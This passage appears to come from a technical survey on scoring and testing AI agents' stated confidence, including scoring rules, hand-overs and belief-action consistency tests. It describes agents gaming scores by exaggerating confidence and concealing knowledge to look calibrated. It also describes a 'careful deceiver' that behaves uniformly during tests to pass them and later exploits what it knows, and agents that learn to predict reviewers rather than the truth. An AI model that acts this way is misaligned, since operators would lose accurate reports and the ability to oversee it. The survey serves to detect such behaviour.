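The theorem requires fixed weights, but in their experiments Raghu and colleagues calculate the weights from each run's length, which the agent doesn't know at the start. They say the theorem then applies separately to runs of each length. This matters if failed runs tend to be longer. Suppose half of all runs succeed, and successful runs take 10 steps while failed runs take 30. The first report has a weight of 2/11 in a successful run and 2/31 in a failed one. Under the Brier or log score, the agent's best first report is then about 0.74 instead of 0.5. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid this problem.

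### What summaries, rankings and calibration checks miss

Many evaluations reduce a run's confidences to one number and score that. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the last confidence, the average, or the minimum, on the principle that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step. Raghu and colleagues show the problem with this using the two-step example above, where the chance is 0.5 at first and then 0.7 or 0.3. The table gives the expected Brier score for three ways of reporting.

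| First report, then second | Score the last | Score the average | Score the minimum | Score both steps, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 (honest) | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.21 | −0.355 |
| 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

If the evaluator scores the minimum report, an honest agent loses points when its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, because the minimum is still 0.5. The agent can avoid this by claiming certainty at the first step, so that the minimum is always its second report, which is accurate. Scoring the average rewards an agent for exaggerating at the second step to offset its lower first report. Scoring only the last report lets the agent report anything before it.

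Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. It depends only on how the runs are ranked, so an agent that moved all its reports into the range from 0.9 to 1, keeping their order, would get the same AUROC. But an operator who intervenes when confidence falls below 0.8 would then never intervene.

Unlike calibration error, the Brier score reflects how well an agent's reports separate tasks likely to succeed from tasks likely to fail. The earlier agent that reports 0.85 for every patch doesn't separate them at all. If half of all tasks have a 0.2 chance of success and half have a 0.8 chance, an agent that reports these chances scores −0.16 on average, and one that always reports 0.5 scores −0.25. Both have zero calibration error.

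### Results on finished runs

Raghu and colleagues tested the score on runs by one open model, Gemma 4 31B. On Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 201 runs finished with a clear outcome, and 44% of them succeeded. The model nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They fitted a curve to half the runs to predict the chance of success from stated confidence, applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. This changed the three common values to about 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

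Recalibration raised the average log score from −6.35 to −0.68, while AUROC changed only from 0.62 to 0.61. Although the rankings were similar, an operator who intervened when reported confidence was below 0.5 would have intervened in almost no runs before recalibration and in all of them afterwards.

The size of the gain in log score depends on the cap placed on reported probabilities. Raghu and colleagues cap them at 0.999999 to avoid infinite penalties, so a report of 1 on a failed run loses 13.8 points. With a cap of 0.99, it would lose 4.6. The Brier score, which needs no cap, rose from −0.543 to −0.243.

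Both scores also show that the model's confidence carried little information about whether it would succeed. Reporting the overall success rate at every step would have scored −0.687 on the log score, only 0.008 below the recalibrated confidence. On the StrategyQA and HotpotQA question sets, the recalibrated confidence beat the same kind of constant forecast by 0.011 and 0.002.

### Runs that hit the step limit

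Long tasks often end without an outcome. Raghu and colleagues started 500 runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 30 steps each. They excluded 192 that ended because the model's output was malformed. Of the other 308 runs, 163 finished and 145 hit the limit.

The average log score was −0.816 on the finished runs alone and −0.657 with the unfinished ones included. The agent's forecasts were the same in both calculations, but the score rose because the evaluator counted every unfinished run as a failure. The recalibrated confidence averaged 0.38, and a forecast of 0.38 on a failed run scores the logarithm of 0.62, or about −0.48. Adding 145 scores near that value raised the average. Including the unfinished runs raised a constant forecast's score by 0.162, slightly more than the agent's 0.159. The score of a confidence measure based on token probabilities, which averaged 0.70,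 fell by 2.07.

The published scores imply that about 72% of the finished runs succeeded, so 0.38 was much too low for them, but it matches the share of all 308 runs that both finished and succeeded. Raghu and colleagues prove that counting unfinished runs as failures elicits the probability that a run finishes in time and succeeds. That probability is the right target for an operator who has no use for late results, but it is too low for one who would grant more time.

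That operator needs an estimate of how often each stopped run would have succeeded. If the estimate is 0.24, the evaluator gives each report 24% of its score for a success plus 76% of its score for a failure. Raghu and colleagues show that this restores strict propriety for the steps that took place, if the estimates are right. They tried it on HotpotQA by resuming runs that had hit a seven-step limit, up to ten times each. In the 87 runs with enough usable continuations, the average success rate was 24%. About two thirds never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. The average log score was −0.574 with these estimates and −0.469 with every run counted as a failure.

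The method also assumes that hitting the limit gives no information about success beyond what the run's record already contains. A limit set in advance satisfies this assumption. Malformed output doesn't, since an agent may be more likely to produce it when a task is going badly, so Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 runs. An operator who regards malformed output as a failure knows the outcome of those runs and can score them as failures.

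### How much agents know partway through

Other work suggests that early confidence is often uninformative and too high. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. AUROC averaged 0.85 at the end of a run but at most 0.60 halfway through. The agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp, so confidence in the current line was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be correct. On command-line tasks, where agents changed course less often, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

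An honest agent can have a low AUROC halfway through a task. If success depends on searches it hasn't thought of yet, its honest estimate stays close to the average success rate. But halfway through the research tasks, the models' average confidence was 77%, and only 31% of the runs succeeded. That gap worsens the average Brier score at that step by at least 0.21.

Hathidara trained agents with a Brier score at every step, which greatly reduced their calibration error. Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. In the simulated household, where only 6% of steps belonged to successful runs, average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The trained agents also became better at recognising from the first step which tasks they would fail. They didn't become clearly better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed, though there was some early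 improvement in a second text-based environment.

Hathidara found that the step number alone ranked steps at least as well as the trained confidence when all steps were pooled, because long runs usually fail. Lin and colleagues also found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast based on the step number. In their tests, pooling hid overconfidence late in the runs, so they check calibration separately at each step number, using only the runs that reach it.

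Two other methods produce one confidence score for the whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) computes it from features of the full record, and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) asks the model once, after its final action, whether it succeeded. These scores can help an operator decide whether to accept the result, but they come too late for someone to take over partway through.

### When low confidence triggers a hand-over

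Suppose half of the coding agent's runs have a 0.8 chance of success at the halfway point, and half have a 0.3 chance. The operator hands a run to an engineer if the agent reports a chance below 0.6 at that point, and the engineer completes 90% of the runs they take over. If the agent reports honestly, the overall success rate rises from 55% to 85%.

But the operator can no longer check the reports of 0.3 against the final outcomes. The reports look far too low because 90% of those runs succeed after the handover. A developer who retrains the agent on these outcomes will teach it to report 0.9 instead. The operator then stops handing over those runs, and 70% of them fail. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this problem for medical risk scores that guide treatment.

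Leaving out the runs the engineer took over distorts earlier reports too. At the start, every run has a 0.55 chance of success. Among the runs that remain, 80% succeed, so an honest first report of 0.55 looks too low. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem, in which outcomes are visible only after certain decisions. Medical researchers have long studied a version called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test.

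The theorem for unfinished runs doesn't help here. Raghu and colleagues state that their assumptions don't hold if a monitor stops a run because it looks likely to fail. The hand-over also changes the policy that defines the target, because an engineer is now involved after a low report.

If the developer trains the agent on the Brier score of its halfway report, how the developer handles these runs also determines the probability the agent learns to report.

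| How the operator scores a run after a hand-over | Best report at a 0.8 chance | Best report at a 0.3 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it 0 points | anything below 0.6 | anything below 0.6 |
| Counts it as a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the final outcome, including the engineer's work | 0.8 | just under 0.6 |
| Lets a random tenth continue and multiplies their scores by ten | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Under the first two methods, the agent hands over every run. Under the first method, adding one point to each Brier score would instead give the agent a reason to exaggerate, as it did with dangerous patches. An agent that gains from finishing without help has the same reason to exaggerate as one facing an approval threshold.

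### Logging confidence without acting on it

The simplest solution is to record the agent's confidence and let every run continue. The policy stays fixed and the operator sees every outcome, so the original theorem applies. In the example, this produces 30 fewer successes per 100 runs than using the engineer, so it works best in a test environment or a short trial. The operator also can't learn from the trial what the agent would report once low confidence has consequences.

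A trial can also test whether interrupting an agent helps at all. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and used it to interrupt agents by undoing the last action or adding a warning. The model had an AUROC of 0.94, but on HotpotQA questions the interruptions cut one agent's success rate by at least 25 points and another's by 0 to 4 points.

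They attribute the difference to two rates: how often intervention rescues a run that would have failed, and how often it spoils one that would have succeeded. Intervention helps if the failure rate without it exceeds the spoiling rate divided by the sum of the two rates. They recommend estimating these from 50 tasks, run with and without intervention. For one agent in the simulated household, intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes, so it would help only if more than 82% of runs failed without it. About 89% failed, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The rates may be very different when a person takes over the whole task, so the operator would need to measure them separately.

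### Letting some flagged runs continue

An operator who wants to keep using hand-overs can let a random share of the flagged runs continue without help. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain why the randomness matters. If every case below a fixed threshold gets the intervention, there are no untreated cases below it to reweight. A randomly chosen group without the intervention gives an unbiased estimate of how well the model predicts. They also reweight the cases that did get the intervention, so that both groups contribute to the estimate.

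*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) adds that the evaluator must create this group on purpose rather than use cases that happened to go untreated. A larger group gives more accurate estimates, but more cases miss out on the benefit of the score. In the coding example, 1,000 runs produce 500 flagged ones. If a tenth of those continue, about 15 of the 50 will succeed, whereas the engineer would have completed 45. The operator loses those 30 successes but gets an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of about 0.065, which is enough to tell 0.3 from 0.5 but not from 0.35. Weighting each continued run by ten is the same inverse-probability method an operator can use when choosing between patches.

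In a long task, the operator should make the draw once per run and keep it hidden from the agent. If the operator drew again at every low report, a run flagged at three steps would have only a one in a thousand chance of continuing, and its score would need a weight of 1,000. As with rejected patches, the operator may be able to let flagged runs continue in a copy of the system while the engineer works on the original.

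### Including the hand-over in the target

The operator could instead ask for the chance that the task will succeed under the whole setup, including the engineer. Every run that finishes then has a usable outcome. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar choice about the role of treatment in clinical prediction models.

This works if something other than the report, such as a separate monitor, triggers the hand-over. If the report itself is the trigger, the forecast is performative and there may be no accurate report. In the example, when the agent's own chance is 0.3, any report below 0.6 brings in the engineer and raises the chance to 0.9, while any other report leaves it at 0.3. As with the hospital forecast, the remedy is for the agent to report one chance of finishing alone and another of finishing with help. The operator can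 check the second number on the runs the engineer takes over, but checking the first still requires letting some flagged runs continue without help.

For some tasks, the operator can avoid the problem by waiting until the agent finishes. Li and colleagues compared agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence fell with agents that finished and started again if their final confidence was low. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers for both models on all three research benchmarks. Restarting also lets the first attempt finish without interference, so an operator who can grade the answer can check every confidence the agent stated along the way. The operator of a database migration that may overwrite customer records can't wait that long and still has to choose among the other methods.

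## Testing whether a model acts on the probabilities it states

An operator who buys a finished coding agent can't change its reward and may not know how the developer trained it. They can only ask for probabilities, watch what the agent does and wait for outcomes. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a stated probability was accurate. If the agent gives a patch a 0.8 chance of working and the patch fails, the failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the true chance was 0.7 as if it was 0.8.

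### How many outcomes reveal an exaggeration

The operator can do better by collecting many patches for which the model reported the same probability. If the true rate is 70%, the share of n patches that work has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). For 100 patches this is about 4.6 percentage points, so an overstatement of 10 points is slightly more than two standard errors. Detecting an overstatement half as large equally reliably takes four times as many patches.

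Two standard errors is a modest standard: with 100 patches, a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest agents detects the 10-point overstatement only about two-thirds of the time. The last column of the table gives the number of patches the same test needs to detect it 90% of the time.

| Stated chance | True chance | Patches for a gap of two standard errors | Patches to catch it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
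| 0.80 | 0.70 | 84 | 190 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 336 | 830 |
| 0.72 | 0.70 | 2,100 | 5,400 |
| 0.71 | 0.70 | 8,400 | 22,000 |

These numbers apply to each level of confidence separately. If the agent reports 0.8 for one patch in ten, the operator must wait for about 1,900 patches to get 190 at that level. Pooling all the reports requires fewer patches, but exaggeration at one level can then cancel understatement at another. The patches must also succeed or fail independently. If 100 patches come in ten batches of ten, and outcomes within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent patches.

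### Calibrated reports that hide information

Some false reports can't be detected even with unlimited outcomes. Suppose the agent rightly believes that half its patches have a 0.95 chance of working and the other half a 0.45 chance, but reports 0.7 for every patch. It is perfectly calibrated, like the earlier agent that always reports 0.85.

This lowers the agent's average Brier score from −0.1475 to −0.21. But an honest agent that couldn't tell the two groups apart would also average −0.21, so an operator who doesn't know what the agent knows can't tell concealment from ignorance.

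A model's stated probabilities can also be informative but badly calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every language model tested was overconfident about its own success, yet most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. An operator can often correct such estimates by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed when the model gives it. This can't add information if an agent answers 0.7 for every task, because its answers don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from the rest.

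However, the agent's choices may reveal probabilities it did not report. Suppose the operator also asks, in a separate conversation, whether to deploy each patch or send it for review. If the agent recommends deploying only the patches it privately rates at 0.95, 95% of those will work, compared with 45% of the rest, even though it reported 0.7 for all of them. About 40 patches would normally be enough to show the difference.

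### Two tests that don't assume the model's goals

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a general method. The tester asks a model for a probability, separately asks it to choose an action, and later learns the outcome. The method doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. It consists of two tests, which we will call the sufficiency test and the monotonicity test.

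The sufficiency test measures whether the action helps predict the outcome once the tester knows the report. If the report is the model's real belief, the action shouldn't help, because the model's choice can depend on the patient or the patch only through that belief, apart from some randomness unrelated to the outcome. This holds whatever the model's goals are, and even if it is risk-averse, chooses partly at random or favours a default action. It also holds if the belief is badly wrong, so a model that honestly reports inaccurate beliefs still passes.

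The argument assumes that the model's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily out of caution, while its reports give too little weight to age. Its actions would then contain information that its reports lack. Yamin and colleagues count this as undisclosed belief, because an observer can't distinguish such a belief from a preference. Without the assumption, a tester could explain any behaviour by saying that the model preferred that action for that patient.

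A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, so the monotonicity test checks whether the reports guide the actions. To pass, the model's choices must shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two actions, the model must choose one of them, such as "deploy", more often at higher reports. With three, such as diagnosing an illness, ruling it out or deferring, the tester gives each action a number for how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Ruling out might get 0, deferring 0.4 and diagnosing 1. If the model rules out illness 80% of the time and defers 20% of the time in the lowest fifth of reports, the average there is 0.08. The average must then rise from each fifth to the next. Since the tester doesn't know the model's values, a program searches for the numbers that make the smallest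 rise as large as possible. If the average still falls somewhere with those numbers, no set of goals of this kind explains the choices.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a tester who assumes nothing about the model's goals can check only these two conditions from reports, actions and outcomes. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that believed the reports could have produced the same data.

### Results on four medical tasks

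Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models assessed patients for structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the other two sets came from probability models built by a pediatrician. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The researchers asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, so that stating a probability could not influence the diagnosis.

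| Model | Fall in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks with strictly monotone choices | Variation when asked again | Change when told of squared-error scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

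All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but the gaps were mostly small. Adding the action to the report reduced the squared error of a prediction by about 5% or 6% for the three stronger settings. For two of these, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, the margin of error included zero. The largest reduction was about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. On the same task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the test even though adding its action didn't improve the prediction at all, so a failure alone is weak evidence of how much a model's report leaves out.

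Choices were strictly monotone in the stated probability for nine combinations of model and task. Six more were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction but sometimes stayed the same when the stated probability changed. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. On the crying task, Llama had the widest monotone margin of any combination but failed the sufficiency test. Its choices there followed its stated probabilities closely but also contained information that those probabilities did not.

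Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be graded by squared error, which is the Brier score with the sign reversed. For three of the four settings, the reports changed no more, or hardly more, than when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed more than twice as much. The announcement is only a sentence in a prompt, and ignoring it has no consequence for the model, so the result is weak evidence of what training on the score would do. Language models do react to some described payoffs, such as the selection bonus that led Zhou and colleagues' agents to raise their confidence.

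The researchers also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of all patients are obese, and a model puts the chance of diabetes at 0.5 for obese patients and 0.2 for the others, it should report the average, 0.35, when it isn't told whether a patient is obese. The models usually departed from this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did. Models that did well when the researchers compared reports with actions didn't necessarily do well on this check.

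### Why an honest model can fail

An honest model can fail the sufficiency test because its reports are noisy. Suppose a model correctly believes that some patches have a 0.8 chance of working and others 0.6, but the number it states is randomly 0.1 too high or too low. It will report 0.7 for some patches of each kind. If it recommends deployment whenever its belief is above 0.7, then among the patches reported at 0.7, those it recommends will work 80% of the time and the others 60%. The recommendation adds information because it depends on the belief itself, not the noisy report. The variation column in the table shows that real reports are about this noisy. A tester can reduce the problem by averaging several reports for each case.

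Another difficulty is that a model may reach different conclusions in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. (Wilder also worked on the medical tests.) For each of 30 cases in three subject areas, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

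If a coding agent's reasoning leads it to a probability of 0.9 in one conversation and 0.6 in another, comparing the first conversation's report with the second's action will make the agent look inconsistent. A tester can avoid this by letting the agent reason once, saving the conversation, and continuing it in two copies. One copy states a probability and the other chooses an action, with neither shown the other's answer.

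### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave models a goal and checked whether they pursued it in line with the probabilities they stated. They first offered seven models a bet on a fair coin, at a market price that implied a 25% chance of heads. A model with $100 should stake all of it on heads to maximise its expected money, or $33 to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every version exactly right. Most of the other four at least chose the right side.

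Pal and colleagues then used real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They asked for each model's confidence, showed it the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most of their bets. Seeing the market price doesn't explain this, because the price might reasonably pull a model's belief towards it but shouldn't normally carry the belief past it. Each model chose the same side about 90% of the time under the two betting goals, so the bets weren't random, and something other than the stated confidence was steadily guiding them.

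In a second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and were told to use a search tool, which always gave the right answer, only if they were unsure. Models mostly searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for some combinations of model and method it was close to zero. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o tended to defend the answers it was confident in and give up the others, while the two Gemini models did no better at this than much smaller open models.

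Calibration correlated only weakly with consistent behaviour, averaging 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 for accuracy on the task. Both figures are rough because they are based on seven models. In the experiment where a user challenged the answers, three open models were more consistent about which answers they defended when they were asked to state their confidence in each one. Asking for a probability can therefore change the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

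### Tests on newer models

The models in Pal and colleagues' study are now old. Smolin and Wilder tested nine newer ones, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

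Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number per case, which they treat as the model's belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions put a pair of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

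These results look more favourable than Pal and colleagues', partly because the measure is less strict. The main analysis allows a different cutoff for each question. A model that consistently bets only at better odds than it should require will count as coherent, because its choices still follow from one number. Pal and colleagues would mark some of its bets as wrong.

Smolin and Wilder also tested the models' cutoffs by wording the same decision in three ways. In the first, they told the model to act if the probability was above one third. In the second, they told it that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, they offered it a bet that won two points or lost one. All three imply a cutoff of one third. Weaker models used different cutoffs for the three versions and often needed a higher probability before betting. This might be risk aversion, and it may explain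 some of the odd bets in the earlier study. GPT-5.6 Terra's cutoffs were closest to the stated ones and changed little with the wording.

Models do worse when deciding whether to withhold an answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10, answering is again worthwhile only when confidence is above about 0.91. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models almost never declined, however large the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, they made the choice their stated confidence implied between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

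Wang and colleagues then applied the correct cutoff themselves, treating a question as declined whenever the model's stated confidence was too low. This improved all ten models' results. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every average remained below zero, the score for declining every question, so the models' stated confidence was still too high to rely on.

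Other experiments suggest that models do have an internal signal that influences such decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to decline. Confidence was a far better predictor of whether a model declined than features of the question were. In Gemma 3 27B, they also found a pattern of internal activity that separated confident from unconfident answers. Strengthening this pattern made the model decline less often, and weakening it made the model decline more often.

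Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and the probabilities the model gave to its answers each captured only part of this internal signal. Such a model would fail the sufficiency test without any intent to mislead. The signal may also not be quite a probability of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) studied four models that don't reason before answering and found that reported confidence was more closely related to whether the model would stand by an answer than to whether the answer was correct. A stated probability can therefore predict a model's behavior well even when it predicts outcomes poorly.

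### False reports that pass

Suppose the coding agent's beliefs all lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and it always reports 0.1 more than it believes. It passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. The operator could recover each belief by subtracting 0.1, so the agent's actions add no information beyond its reports, and its choices still shift steadily as its reports rise. An agent that believes 0.7, reports 0.8 and deploys at beliefs above 0.7 behaves exactly like an honest agent that believes 0.8 and is more cautious. Any distortion will pass in the same way if a higher belief always gets a higher report.

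Comparing this agent's reports with outcomes will expose it, given enough patches. Telling the agent to deploy only above a stated cutoff can also help. If it applies the cutoff to its real beliefs, it will refuse some patches that it reported as good enough. The sufficiency test can detect agents that give the same report for different beliefs, such as agents whose reports cluster at an approval threshold, if they treat the patches in the cluster differently in some other decision.

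A careful deceiver can pass every test. The agent that reports 0.7 for all its patches can also recommend the same action for all of them during the test, which makes it look exactly like an agent that can't tell good patches from bad ones. It gives up whatever it could have gained from better choices, but it can start using its knowledge afterwards. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't exclude deliberate deception by a sophisticated agent. Passing means only that the tester hasn't refuted the reports. Testing more kinds of decision forces a deceptive agent to give up more, since it has to act as if it knows less than it does in all of them, but no fixed set of tests covers every later decision.

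### Whether there is a belief to report

All this assumes that the agent has a belief p that its report can match or misstate. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Interpretationists say a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, Smolin and Wilder's results support attributing beliefs to the strongest models, since one number predicts many different choices. Representationalists say a belief is a particular kind of internal state, so predicting actions well from outside isn't enough. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment comes closer to meeting this standard, because it changed an internal state and the behaviour changed with it.

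Pal and colleagues suggest that their models may produce a different internal confidence for each kind of question rather than have a fixed one. They think it equally plausible that a fixed confidence exists and that current methods measure it badly. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the hidden number is a belief. If half the variation in a model's answers depends on the reasoning it happens to write, any such belief may also belong more to one conversation than to the model as a whole.

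An operator can use scoring rules without settling whether the model has beliefs. Either way, training on a strictly proper score pushes the model's reports towards the observed success rate for each kind of case the network can distinguish. The question matters more when a report is wrong. Calling the report a lie implies that the model believed something else and concealed it. If the model has only a collection of habits for answering different questions, a mismatch between its reports and its actions is an inconsistency among those habits, and punishing dishonesty is the wrong remedy.

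### Questions that never resolve

Operators can't score a model's answers to some of the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a program contains a flaw that no reviewer can find, because they never observe the outcome. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to answer such questions honestly. The reward can depend only on what the developers observe, so if they never observe the answer, they have to reward agreement with somebody's judgement of it.

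One of their examples is an agent that learns from an engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. Suppose the engineer is right about every piece of code in training. An agent that reports whether the code is correct then gives the same answers, and earns the same rewards, as an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict. Their answers would differ only on code that fools the engineer.

The same holds for probabilities, as with the faulty grader discussed earlier. If the agent believes a new program has a 0.1 chance of being correct and a 0.95 chance of getting the engineer's approval, a Brier score based on the engineer's verdict rewards a report of 0.95.

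Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent capable enough to earn the highest reward in all circumstances ends up predicting the engineer. They also prove that if the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce one that predicts the engineer. This second theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, only that training may produce them. It also doesn't rule out methods that look at more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using information about the system's internal workings as feedback.

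They also point out that a scoring rule rewards honesty only when the forecaster receives the score. A deployed agent usually receives no score, so even a perfect score in training would leave this problem open.

A developer can plant bugs that ordinary reviewers miss, train the agent only on those reviewers' verdicts, and then ask it how likely the programs with planted bugs are to be correct. An agent that answers 0.95 is predicting the reviewers' verdicts. One that answers 0.1 has done well on this kind of bug, but there may be other kinds that nobody knows how to plant.

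The developer can also check whether answers are consistent with each other, for instance whether the stated chances that a program is safe and that it is unsafe add up to 1. This check doesn't require knowing the outcome, but an agent that consistently predicts the reviewers' judgments would pass.

### An order of checks

An operator with a finished coding agent can start with the cheapest checks and stop when one of them rules out the intended use.

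1. Look at the reports before any outcomes arrive. If nearly all of them are 0.9 or 0.95, or many are exactly at the approval threshold, they will be of little help in choosing between patches.
2. Run a trial in which the reports decide nothing, so that every patch gets an outcome. Compare stated and observed success rates at the confidence levels that matter, with about 190 independent patches at a level to find a 10-point overstatement.
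3. Compare the agent's Brier score with the score from always stating the overall success rate. An agent that does no better is either ignorant or hiding what it knows.
4. Let the agent reason about each patch once, then ask for a probability in one copy of the conversation and a decision in another. Check whether the decision improves predictions of the outcome, and by how much, and whether decisions to deploy become more common as the reports rise.
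5. State the cutoff for deploying, first as a probability, then as the costs of each mistake, then as a bet. If the reports are accurate but the agent ignores the cutoff, let a program apply it to the reports instead of leaving the decision to the agent.
6. Repeat the trial on similar patches, telling the agent that its report will decide whether it may deploy. If its reports rise while the success rate stays the same, it has a stake in approval, and the results of the first trial won't carry over to real use.
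7. For questions that never resolve, test the agent on similar ones where an expensive investigation can find the answer and an ordinary reviewer would get it wrong. Don't use its reports on the remaining questions as the only safeguard for an action that the operator can't undo.
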